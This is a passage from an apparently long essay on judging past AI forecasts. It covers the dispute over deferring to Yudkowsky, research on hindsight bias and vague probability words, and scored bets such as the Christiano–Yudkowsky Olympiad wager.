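Ngo objected mainly to the conclusion that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other careful people, which he called "transparently false". He argued that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The people without embarrassing predictions mostly haven't made large claims, often because they couldn't come up with the important ideas themselves. Deferring less to people who have made visible mistakes favours those who say little or repeat the consensus.

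Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probability estimates unusually good. He doubted, for example, that the first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously is now the most reliable judge of whether it is true. Early proponents of a theory may be attached to it, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

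Branwen argued that a critic who cites researchers moving away from Yudkowsky's most extreme views should also count how far everyone else has moved towards them. Yudkowsky was almost alone when he began warning about AI, and a whole field now takes the danger seriously. Garfinkel replied with an imaginary forecaster who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but the new estimates were still much closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster had noticed something important but was probably still overconfident.

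The comparison still works in 2026. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years is much higher than Garfinkel's earlier estimate for the whole century. Christiano's estimate supports Yudkowsky's claim that the danger is serious and urgent, but gives little support to a figure of 95% or 99%.

Even if Yudkowsky were the best individual judge, everyone else's combined view might deserve more weight than his. One commenter observed that the average of several experts' judgments is often more accurate than the best expert's. Garfinkel had suggested giving a lot of weight to such an average, but warned that people who choose to study AI risk may be more worried than the evidence justifies.

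After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either dropped the claim about how much to defer or defended it more explicitly, and that his central thesis could fairly be called "importantly under-supported". In hindsight, he would also have explained how he found the examples, and he might have left out the coherence arguments. But he still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. Bensinger disliked the post but agreed that people should discuss these records publicly.

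### How much the weight matters

Ngo and Shah then argued about whether any of this would change what people do. Ngo agreed that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's literal probabilities. He preferred to correct them for overconfidence and then give the corrected view a good deal of weight, which he thought differed little in practice from Garfinkel's advice.

Shah had brought up the idea of an organisation devoted to improving Yudkowsky's health, so that he could do more research, and Ngo used it to show how small. Suppose its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo thinks 10% likely. Someone choosing between complete deference to one or the other faces a ninefold difference. But hardly anyone has to make that choice. Suppose every other researcher agrees with Ngo. A donor who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will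 put the chance at about 0.1. A donor who halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, and then gives the result 30% of the weight, gets

$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205.$$

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable, and Ngo thought a factor of two was negligible next to the other uncertainties in funding alignment research.

Shah called this a crazy way to compare charities. By the same reasoning, if supporters of a charity that treats children for parasitic worms think they are 70% likely to be right about it, and sceptics say 50%, the two sides disagree about its value by only a factor of 1.4. The calculation leaves out how much good each option would do compared with the alternatives, and people can disagree about that by orders of magnitude.

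Another of Shah's examples was work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity, which protects the long-term future only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, this work keeps only one ten-thousandth of its value. At 95% it keeps a twentieth, and at Shah's own estimate of under 50% it keeps more than half. Shah also said he would give a typical reading list of alignment papers more than a 50% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, and guessed that Yudkowsky would give it less than 1%.

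Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask how much someone would change the weight they give Yudkowsky. Suppose a donor averages Yudkowsky's estimate of a project's value with everyone else's, and nobody thinks the project is harmful. Raising Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 30% can at most triple the average or reduce it by about 22%, even if the estimates differ by a factor of a million. So Ngo is right about people who already give Yudkowsky ordinary weight and wonder whether to give him more. Shah is right about anyone who has adopted Yudkowsky's view entirely, because that person would dismiss nearly all the work on pandemics. Garfinkel had those readers in mind, and his advice could matter enormously for them.

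Tripling also matters. Shah pointed out that if a community sends 20% of its recruits to work on Yudkowsky's research agenda instead of 10%, twice as many people will spend years on it.

### Deferring to a worldview

Ngo developed his side of the argument into a general theory in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He thinks people go wrong when they average experts' probabilities one question at a time. In his example, one adviser says that a student will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another says that the student will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. If the first adviser gives a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there, and the second gives 10% and 90%, each sees a 9% chance that the student will get in and be happy. A student who averages the answers separately gets 50% for each question and a 25% chance of both, which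 is higher than either adviser's estimate.

He would combine the recommendations of each worldview, as if each had a party in a parliament. A party would get votes in proportion to how useful its advice has been, and would use them on the decisions it cares about most. Yudkowsky's party might then win some teaching time for promising new researchers without cutting off funding for pandemic prevention.

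In this system overconfidence matters less, because it often doesn't affect the advice. Someone who thinks nanotechnology has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years will probably recommend preparing for it, as would someone who thinks the chance is 90%. This holds for choosing research topics, but not for every decision. Suppose a drastic policy would remove the risk from AI but had a 20% chance of causing an equally bad disaster. It would be a good bet for someone who puts the AI risk at 95% and a terrible one for someone who puts it at 5%.

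The theory is also hard to apply. Shah agreed that good past advice would be a better guide than accurate beliefs if anyone could measure it. But people see an expert's beliefs much more often than the results of the expert's advice, and even organisations that study their own impact find it very hard to estimate. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was an easy case, since he got people to work on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky's influence had probably been good, but several machine-learning researchers had told Shah they associated alignment with "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

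A commenter on Ngo's essay thought it took the wrong approach altogether, arguing that a worldview usually gives strong predictions about only a few things. On most questions, at most one worldview gives a strong prediction, so people can combine worldviews claim by claim after all. This fits Yudkowsky's record well, since a person can give weight to his ideas about why a powerful AI would be hard to control without accepting his ideas about how someone would build it.

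One writer took a more radical position in a comment on *Ingroup deference*, an essay about when to trust insiders. The writer doubted that deferring about beliefs makes sense as a concept, and argued that people should very rarely base decisions on all-things-considered probabilities. Someone who defies a consensus is more likely to be wrong, but may find valuable work that everyone else has missed. This is good advice for a researcher choosing a project, but less useful to a government, which can't try many unlikely ideas and hope that one succeeds.

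For someone who has to act on a probability of catastrophe, Garfinkel's practical advice to listen to Yudkowsky without adopting his estimate holds up against most of these objections. Garfinkel's ranking of Yudkowsky alongside any other careful thinker is harder to defend, at least on the question of which dangers deserve attention, because very few of those thinkers had noticed the danger from AI when Yudkowsky did.

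### The argument since 2022

People have kept returning to the dispute. In August 2023 someone posted a much harsher attack on Yudkowsky's judgement. According to the links under Garfinkel's post, it scored 46 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 14 on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's influence is strongest. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum were still linking to Garfinkel's post in December 2025 and January 2026.

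The argument also came up around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares of MIRI in September 2025. Yudkowsky had been attacking a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used comparisons with the brain to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. He called its median date of about 2050 "nuts in retrospect". One LessWrong commenter, who had just read the book, objected that he never mentioned the report's wide range, which included about a 25% chance by 2040. A defender had just argued that a remark Yudkowsky made in 2021 implied a median of about 2040, or a 50% chance by then, and the commenter thought the difference between 25% and 50% was negligible. The commenter preferred Yudkowsky's position in the book, that dates are very hard to forecast and that his argument doesn't depend on them. The commenter later retracted the complaint,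 admitting to being "just cross".

If transformative AI arrives by 2040, a 50% forecast will score one bit better than the report's 25%. If it doesn't, the report's forecast will score about 0.6 bits better. Neither result would justify calling the other side's forecast nuts. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, as many people now expect, the score will depend on how much probability each side gave to the 2020s, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for those years in his 2021 remark.

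## How hindsight and vague wording inflate credit

People argued over what Yudkowsky had meant by a median date for AGI "well before 2050" only after other people's forecasts had moved. By then, his defenders and critics had reasons to prefer different readings. Arguments like this go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Hindsight makes events seem more predictable than they were, and loose wording lets readers decide afterwards which prediction the author made.

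### The three forms of hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, distinguish three forms:

- **Memory distortion:** people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen").
- **Inevitability:** people think nothing else could have happened ("It had to happen").
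- **Foreseeability:** people think they could have seen it coming ("I knew it would happen").

If a researcher gave language models a 10% chance in 2018 and now remembers saying 30%, that memory distortion makes the forecast seem better than it was. Believing that language models were inevitable, however, reduces the credit for predicting them, because nobody deserves much praise for expecting something that had to happen. A person can have one form of hindsight bias without the others. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, while their ratings of how inevitable and foreseeable it had been went down. So someone can sincerely say that nobody saw language models coming and still misremember their own forecast.

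People can learn from an outcome without hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor who fails to find a tumour in an X-ray that looks normal. A colleague with a later, clearer X-ray should use it to treat the patient, but can't fairly use it to blame the first doctor. Similarly, GPT-3's success was a good reason to expect more from GPT-4, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers should have known in 2018 what GPT-3 would do.

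### What the experiments found

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiments on students in Israel. The students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and saw four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one ending as true, a different ending for each group, so most of these students were told something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

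Students who read no ending gave a British victory 34% on average, and students who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students rated an ending as more probable when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave an ending, and the effect was larger for endings that had seemed improbable. For an improbable outcome, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability, which adds almost one bit of credit, about as much as Yudkowsky gained over Christiano from the Mathematical Olympiad question.

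Fischhoff then told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The instruction hardly helped, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the ending. Those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points too high for it.

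This third result affects the baseline for measuring credit. The invented forecaster who gave text prediction 10% earned 2.3 bits over a field that gave it 2%. If people now imagine that the field gave it 4%, that credit falls to 1.3 bits. Hindsight can therefore reduce the credit of people who published a number, yet help those who didn't, because others will supply a generous number for them.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied memory directly. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months afterwards, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

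For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. For things that hadn't happened, fewer students, 57%, remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

Of the events to which the students had originally given no chance, 10% occurred, as far as the students knew. But almost none of the events they remembered rating below 30% had occurred. Someone who remembered their forecasts this way would see little reason to get better at making them.

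People also misremember how confident they were. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that 399 people tended to remember their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been. The training it tested didn't reduce this error. Dario Amodei recalled seven years later that he gave scaling a 50% chance in 2019, so his figure could easily be off by more than the errors in these studies.

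Hindsight bias is moderate on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. With groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close.

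Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. Given the two meta-analyses, the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on any one of these studies, but it would be a mistake to subtract a constant 10.8 points from every judgement made in hindsight.

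### When the words survive but their meaning changes

The Nixon study applies directly to what people remember thinking about AI. It applies less well to published essays, since anyone can still read the ">10%" in Christiano's 2016 essay. But hindsight can also change how people read an essay, as it did for Fischhoff's students, who had a text in front of them and read it differently because they knew the ending.

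He asked the students to rate how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One statement was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Its relevance was rated 4.3 by students who read no ending, 5.8 by those who thought the British had won, and 4.1 by those who thought the Gurkhas had. Students who had to ignore the ending still believed they would have noticed the statement's importance without knowing the ending.

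Hindsight can also change how people read Shane Legg's 2009 post. After GPT-2, readers notice the phrase "hierarchical temporal generative models" because it sounds like a description of a language model. But the post also relies on what neuroscientists had told Legg about reinforcement learning in the brain. If imitating the brain's reward system had led to general AI instead, people would now be quoting the sentences about reinforcement learning, and the generative models would look like a detail.

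A good explanation makes hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that an outcome seems more inevitable when people can tell a coherent story about it, and that even a surprising outcome can seem this way once they have explained it. The success of language models is easy to explain. The internet contains much of what people know, and a network can't predict the text well without learning some of it. Branwen knew this argument before GPT-3 and found it unconvincing. It seems much more persuasive now than it did then because we have seen the models succeed.

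None of this proves that a particular admirer of Legg or Christiano is biased. The experiments measured averages, mostly for short passages that readers had no stake in, and participants didn't have to award credit to an author. Some of the change in people's views may also be justified. Fischhoff points out that a judge who has seen two Gurkha victories in four similar wars should raise their estimate of the odds after seeing another. Similarly, the success of language models is some evidence that they were always more promising than most researchers thought. The mistake is to assume that a reader in 2015 already had that evidence.

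### How vague wording earns credit

Even a reader with no hindsight bias could give a vague prediction too much credit, because it would have fitted many other outcomes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Nostradamus, a sixteenth-century French astrologer, became one of the most popular searches on Google. Yafeh and Heath (2003), in *Nostradamus's Clever 'Clairvoyance'*, chose ten of his verses that mention a city and fire. They asked some Stanford students whether each verse might have predicted the attacks, and others whether it might have predicted the German bombing of London in the Second World War.

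The students almost never said yes, but they said "maybe" to an average of 3.2 verses for September 11 and 2.8 for London. The two groups mostly picked the same verses. In one, fire shakes the earth and "two great rocks" go to war; 68% of students thought it might predict September 11, and 61% thought it might predict the London bombing. Only 12% and 17% thought so of a verse in which no inhabitant of the great city survives, because that specific claim didn't match either event.

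Yafeh and Heath then randomly paired 13 verses about war with 13 wars, and on average 29% of students thought a verse might have predicted its war. When they shuffled the lines of different verses together, the figure was 34%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the shuffled verses did about as well as the real ones.

Unlike astrologers, AI forecasters gave reasons and wrote about a definite technology. But several also wrote a great deal. Suppose someone makes 50 vague remarks about the future of AI, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to fit whatever happens. There is a 92% chance that at least one will seem to fit, and people will quote the ones that do.

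Many statements about AI describe a clear event but give its probability in a vague word or phrase. Sherman Kent, who helped run the US Office of National Estimates, asked his colleagues what "serious possibility" meant in one of their reports. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Kent had taken it to mean about 65%, while his colleagues' answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Adam Kucharski recently put 19 such phrases to more than 5,000 people in an online quiz. In Thimons's (2026) analysis, *Tidy Tuesday*, the middle 80% of answers ranged from 60% to 85% for "likely" and from 15% to 60% for "could happen". "Realistic possibility" varied most, from 25% to 80%, although it officially means 40–50% in Britain, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The participants were mostly well educated and native speakers of English, so poor English doesn't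 explain the differences.

A hypothetical forecaster wrote in 2015 that language models "could happen" to be the route to AGI, when the field put the probability at 5%. The forecaster now scores $\log_2(0.60/0.05)$, or 3.6 bits, if "could happen" meant 60%, but only 1.6 bits if it meant 15%.

The larger problem is that people can choose the number after seeing the result. If language models succeed, the forecaster's friends say that "could happen" was a bold claim and count it as 60%. If they fail, the friends say that it was only a possibility and count it as 15%, which loses just 0.16 bits. Now suppose that the forecaster knew nothing special and the true chance was 5%. The expected score would be

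$$0.05 \times 3.58 - 0.95 \times 0.16 \approx +0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

The gain is tiny, but a forecaster who knew no more than the field should not expect any gain. If either number had been fixed in advance, that forecaster would expect to lose 0.07 bits at 15% or a full bit at 60%. The score is worth using because it penalizes exaggeration. Flexible wording removes that penalty, and the gains add up over many predictions.

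Readers understand a probability word much better when the number is written next to it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. Readers' average agreement with the official meaning was 32% with words alone and 66% when the sentence gave the numerical range in brackets. Putting the range behind a link or in a pop-up made little difference. Christiano's ">10%" is therefore much better than a bare "reasonable chance", even though it sets only a lower limit.

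### How experts defend failed forecasts

A flexible reading can make a failed forecast look right, as well as make a successful one look more impressive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and then asking them about the results. Collins, summarising Tetlock's book on this work in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that many of the experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. It is hard to persuade people that they were wrong if they remember being right. The experts had also usually calculated their odds as if their own view of the world were certainly correct. Richard Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky might have done something similar by leaving other people's disagreement out of his figures.

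When the experts did accept that a forecast had failed, they had several defences. CXO Advisory lists three from Tetlock's book: the timing was off, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts were more willing to believe history had nearly gone differently when this protected one of their own forecasts. They would say a failed forecast had almost come true, but they resisted the idea that a correct one had almost failed.

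These defences can be true. Jan Leike's six-year forecast for AGI looks too early, but it may still have been better than his colleagues' forecasts. It is fair to say "the timing was off" as long as the timing counts as a miss. The close-call defence should apply to successes as well as failures. If a supporter of DeepMind's virtual worlds says that they might have worked with more computing power, we should also ask how close language models came to failing. Before GPT-3, Branwen suspected that the gains from scale were starting to tail off. If he had been right, believers in scaling would have had the same reasons for their belief but would get no credit for it.

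### One claim, three readings

Yudkowsky later said that in 2008 he had argued, against Robin Hanson, roughly that simple architectures would generalise. A reader at the time could have interpreted this claim in at least three ways. The table scores each interpretation for an author who was 80% sure, using invented probabilities for the field.

| Precise reading | What would have counted against it | Result by late 2026 | Field's probability in 2008 | Author's credit at 80% |
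|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One method:** a single learning method, with small changes, will match or beat specialised methods in vision, speech and language. | Each field still needs its own method. | True | 30% | +1.4 bits |
| **One system:** a single trained network will do many kinds of intellectual work, including tasks its makers didn't train it for. | Every kind of task needs a separate network. | True | 5% | +4.0 bits |
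| **Human-like learning:** a simply designed system will learn such work from about as much experience as a person needs. | It needs far more experience than a person. | False so far | 5% | −2.2 bits |

Versions of the transformer now handle speech, images and text, which settles the question of whether one method can work for many kinds of data. GPT-3 and its successors settled whether a single system can do many different tasks, but they learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

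So the same sentence, held with the same confidence, scores anywhere from a loss of 2.2 bits to a gain of 4, depending on how it is read. A reader today will naturally think of the single system, because ChatGPT is one, and that reading gives the most credit. In 2008, "generalise" could just as well have suggested a child who learns what a dog is from two or three examples.

Yudkowsky's other writing supports more than one reading. The closest passage that 1a3orn found, about an AI that could learn many jobs, fits the reading about a single system. But Yudkowsky also thought that AI would need little of the knowledge people had built up and that a small team might build it, which better fits the reading about human-like learning.

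If the surrounding text doesn't settle the matter, we can divide the credit. Suppose a reader in 2008 would have thought the three readings equally likely. For that reader, the sentence gave the single system a probability of 80% if that was what it meant, and otherwise left it at the field's 5%. This averages to

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.80 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.05 = 0.30,$$

which earns 2.6 bits, where the generous reading earned 4. The same averaging gives human-like learning 30% too, and its failure so far costs 0.4 bits. An author who wanted all 4 bits could have had them by writing one more sentence in 2008.

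The same exercise would work on Christiano's "no qualitatively new ideas", which is much easier to satisfy if pretraining counts as an old idea.

### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to be enough. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about having people think of other explanations for the outcome. Changing the procedure that judges follow seems safer than relying on them to try harder.

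Judges could decide what would have counted against a claim before deciding whether it came true. For an old text, they can imagine a different outcome and ask whether the text would have fitted it just as well. Yafeh and Heath's students were fooled largely because they didn't do this.

Suppose that DeepMind's virtual world Gaia had produced general AI in 2022, while language models had never become more than good autocomplete. Christiano's 2016 essay would look at least as prophetic as it does now, because he expected developers to reach superhuman AI with familiar methods and reinforcement learning. Legg's 2009 post would also hold up well. But the remark about compressing text in the 2011 paper by Sutskever, Martens and Hinton would look like a curiosity, and Geoffrey Irving's "Language Is Enough" would look wrong.

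By this test, Christiano's essay deserves credit over people who thought AGI needed a new theory of intelligence, a view that both the real world and the imaginary one count against. It doesn't deserve credit over the people who built Gaia, because it would have fitted their success too. Irving's paper made a claim about text that could have turned out wrong, and Christiano's essay didn't.

Hiding the author's name is another remedy. An editor could collect passages written from 2008 to 2018 about the future of AI, including plenty by people who expected other methods to succeed, and remove the names. Judges would then rate how likely each passage made several routes to advanced AI seem. This would address loyalty and dislike, which probably explain a good part of the disagreement about Yudkowsky, but hindsight would remain. It would be hard to find a competent judge who hadn't heard of ChatGPT,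 and Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome they had learned only minutes before.

The best substitute for a judge who doesn't know the outcome is somebody who read the text when it was new. In 2009, Carl Shulman asked Legg how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window, which shows how the forecast looked to a well-informed reader that year. A LessWrong comment written during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shows how Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks looked to a reader then. Such comments are scarce and don't come from typical readers, but they can't contain any hindsight about language models.

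The order in which a judge works may also matter. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely an outcome had been, both with hindsight and as if they didn't know what had happened. Two weeks later, the researchers asked them to judge it again as if they didn't know. People who had ended the earlier session with hindsight gave the actual outcome a 63% chance, while those who had ended it by imagining themselves back before the event gave it 54%. A judge could therefore end each session by writing down how things looked before the outcome was known, and use those notes when returning to the text.

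Reading whole documents is probably the most useful remedy. A LessWrong post called *Hindsight bias* attributes the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth. A commenter noticed the error after a short search of the cited paper for "Gurkha" and "British" found neither word, and others traced the experiment to a paper Fischhoff wrote alone. The error was harmless, like the confusion of Leike with Legg.

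Sometimes a search turns up foresight that people had forgotten. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* discusses whether the feeling that "we could've seen this coming" is only hindsight bias. Its example is "boxing", the old idea of keeping a dangerous AI on a sealed computer. As far as its author knew, nobody had pointed out that companies might simply connect increasingly general AI to the internet for profit. The researcher Kaj Sotala replied that he had discussed such commercial incentives in publications from 2015 and 2018, though without details such as widely usable pretrained models. He also distinctly remembered making the point more bluntly in online comments, but he couldn't find them. He can claim credit for the publications. The comments may well have existed, but the Nixon study gives us reason to doubt memories of this kind.

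A whole document also contains the author's failed predictions. 1a3orn's verdict on the debate with Hanson is more useful than a page of quotations because it comes from a search of about 700 pages. But someone still has to decide which sentences count as predictions, and knowing the outcome makes some sentences look more important than others. Listing every claim about the future before scoring any would help, as would having an admirer and a critic make separate lists.

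### Can an AI judge avoid the bias?

A language model could do much of this reading in minutes, without the bias of old friendships in the field. But unlike Fischhoff's uninformed students, it has been exposed to the outcome. Its training text includes the success of language models and years of argument about who foresaw it, so it may repeat the most common verdict on Christiano or Yudkowsky. This is the main difficulty with Luke Muehlhauser's exercise, in which Claude assessed four documents from before 2015. Telling a model to judge as if it were 2008 is much like the instruction that hardly helped Fischhoff's informed students, and a model's assurance that it has ignored the outcome is no better evidence than theirs was.

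People who test AI systems on forecasting have the same problem, which they call leakage. If a model learned the answer to a question during training, it can recall the answer without forecasting anything. Testers can ask about events after the training data ends, but a model with internet access may find the answer online. Limiting the search to old pages doesn't fully prevent this, because a page with an old date may contain later changes. The wording of a question can also leak information. Anyone asked how well a passage from 2008 predicted large language models can guess that they turned out to be important.

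In principle, developers could train a judge only on text written before GPT-1. They would also have to keep people who rate its answers in 2026 from passing on what they know during later stages of training, and ask it about many possible routes to AGI at once so that the question didn't reveal the answer. Such a model could read Christiano's essay much as a well-read stranger would have in 2017. It might be a poor judge of technical arguments, but its mistakes wouldn't come from hindsight.

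Present models are better suited to tasks that don't require ignorance of the outcome. A model can list every prediction in a long document, remove the names, or suggest readings that a human judge has overlooked, and people can check all of this against the text. Researchers could also measure a model's hindsight bias by repeating Fischhoff's experiment on it. They would choose events from after its training ended and tell separate copies of the model different outcomes. If every copy gave the same estimate of how predictable the event had been, that would be some reason to trust the model's judgement of old predictions. It would be weaker evidence for trusting its judgement of predictions about language models, because every copy would have information about the real outcome.

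## Predictions that can be scored: bets, forecasts and dated scenarios

Hindsight and loose wording are much less of a problem when someone has written down an event, a date and a probability. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this once, after many hours of trying.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025, twice the Metaculus figure at the time. Christiano started at 4%, then moved to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds and seeing that four solved problems were sometimes enough for gold.

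Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, under set time limits. Silver and bronze would not count, because he thought they were much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%. So when a DeepMind system reached silver standard in July 2024, it did not settle the bet.

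Even these terms left room for a dispute. Yudkowsky had originally said "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". If a model finished that November had solved July's problems, he could have claimed a win under that wording while Christiano denied it under the published terms. Traders on the play-money prediction site Manifold argued about a similar case in the comments on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Some wanted to test a new model on the 2024 problems and count the result, but Christiano answered that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

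According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Google's model also won gold. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost, and the market paid out. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky gained the one bit at stake.

Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to publish a higher probability in advance if he wanted more credit for a success, but Yudkowsky left his at 16%. A commenter who said 30% scored 1.9 bits better than Christiano. Christiano was uneasy about this aspect of the bet and would have preferred one in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view.

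Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests. He usually counted the sixth problem as the hardest, but counted the third instead if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 neither gold-medal model solved the sixth. So Christiano was right about this, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability to compare with his.

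Christiano expected the result of the main bet to be mostly noise. He had never worked on theorem proving, so he was testing a hunch. He expects smooth progress where many people are working on something valuable, but in 2022 theorem proving had little investment, little economic value and almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods.

Yet he had announced that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Each change at least doubles the odds, so the result can be strong evidence about AI even if it is weak evidence about the two forecasters.

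The bet was also more relevant to language models than the discussion in 2022 suggested. Commenters mostly had in mind formal theorem provers and special-purpose solvers. One, a former Olympiad medallist, argued that a program could probably already solve most of the geometry problems by turning them into algebra. But OpenAI stressed that its winning system was "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system", in a statement reproduced on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Neither man had bet on the method, so Yudkowsky's bit of credit is only for timing.

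### Why they found so little to bet on

In the conversations that led to the bet, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent hours looking for a more central question to bet on. One obstacle was that Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought their own theory fitted the present. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a trend, hearing Christiano offer to bet that it would continue, and protesting, "No that is MY trend". Each thought the other's theory would have done worse if the other man had been forced to apply it without looking at the data.

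Their theories also make predictions about different periods. Christiano expects smooth change in whatever many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travel. Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew after earlier machines had failed, and he doubted that anyone could have predicted it from trends in transport. His view is consistent with almost anything happening in the years before AGI.

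Yudkowsky could name events that would favour Christiano, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. But Christiano's theory didn't require them to happen soon, so Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet if they didn't. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was that the world would end before the economy had a few years of very fast growth, and nobody could collect winnings if that came true. Christiano offered to concede early if, for example, growth jumped from under 10% to 50% in a year, though he found this unsatisfying.

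Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a central question when they discussed how much a single idea can achieve. Christiano said he would be surprised by a new idea that helped more than quadrupling the computing power. When Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, Christiano checked the original paper and found that its gain on translation was worth about 100 times the computing power for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but expected such jumps to shrink as each field grew. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory on translation by a factor of ten the next year. They never turned this into a bet, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to settle one for expensive models.

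In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he didn't expect AGI to come from "Stack More Layers". He thought it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. But he and Christiano couldn't agree on what counted as a big insight. Yudkowsky's example was learning how to train deep networks without the signals inside them exploding or dying out, which Christiano regarded as an accumulation of small insights. So nobody can say whether the reasoning models of 2024 involved one of the big insights Yudkowsky predicted.

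### The bet on the Riemann hypothesis that they didn't make

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still unproved in 2021. That year Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky instead estimated the chance that a machine would prove it before the end of the world, giving 40% if only about five years remained and 65% if there was longer.

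On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). World growth is nowhere near 7%. Yudkowsky's numbers were for a different question from Christiano's, so they can't be scored fairly. If they had been for the same question, Yudkowsky would have gained between 0.3 and 1 bit. The two men would also have had to decide whether a proof by a person and a machine together counted.

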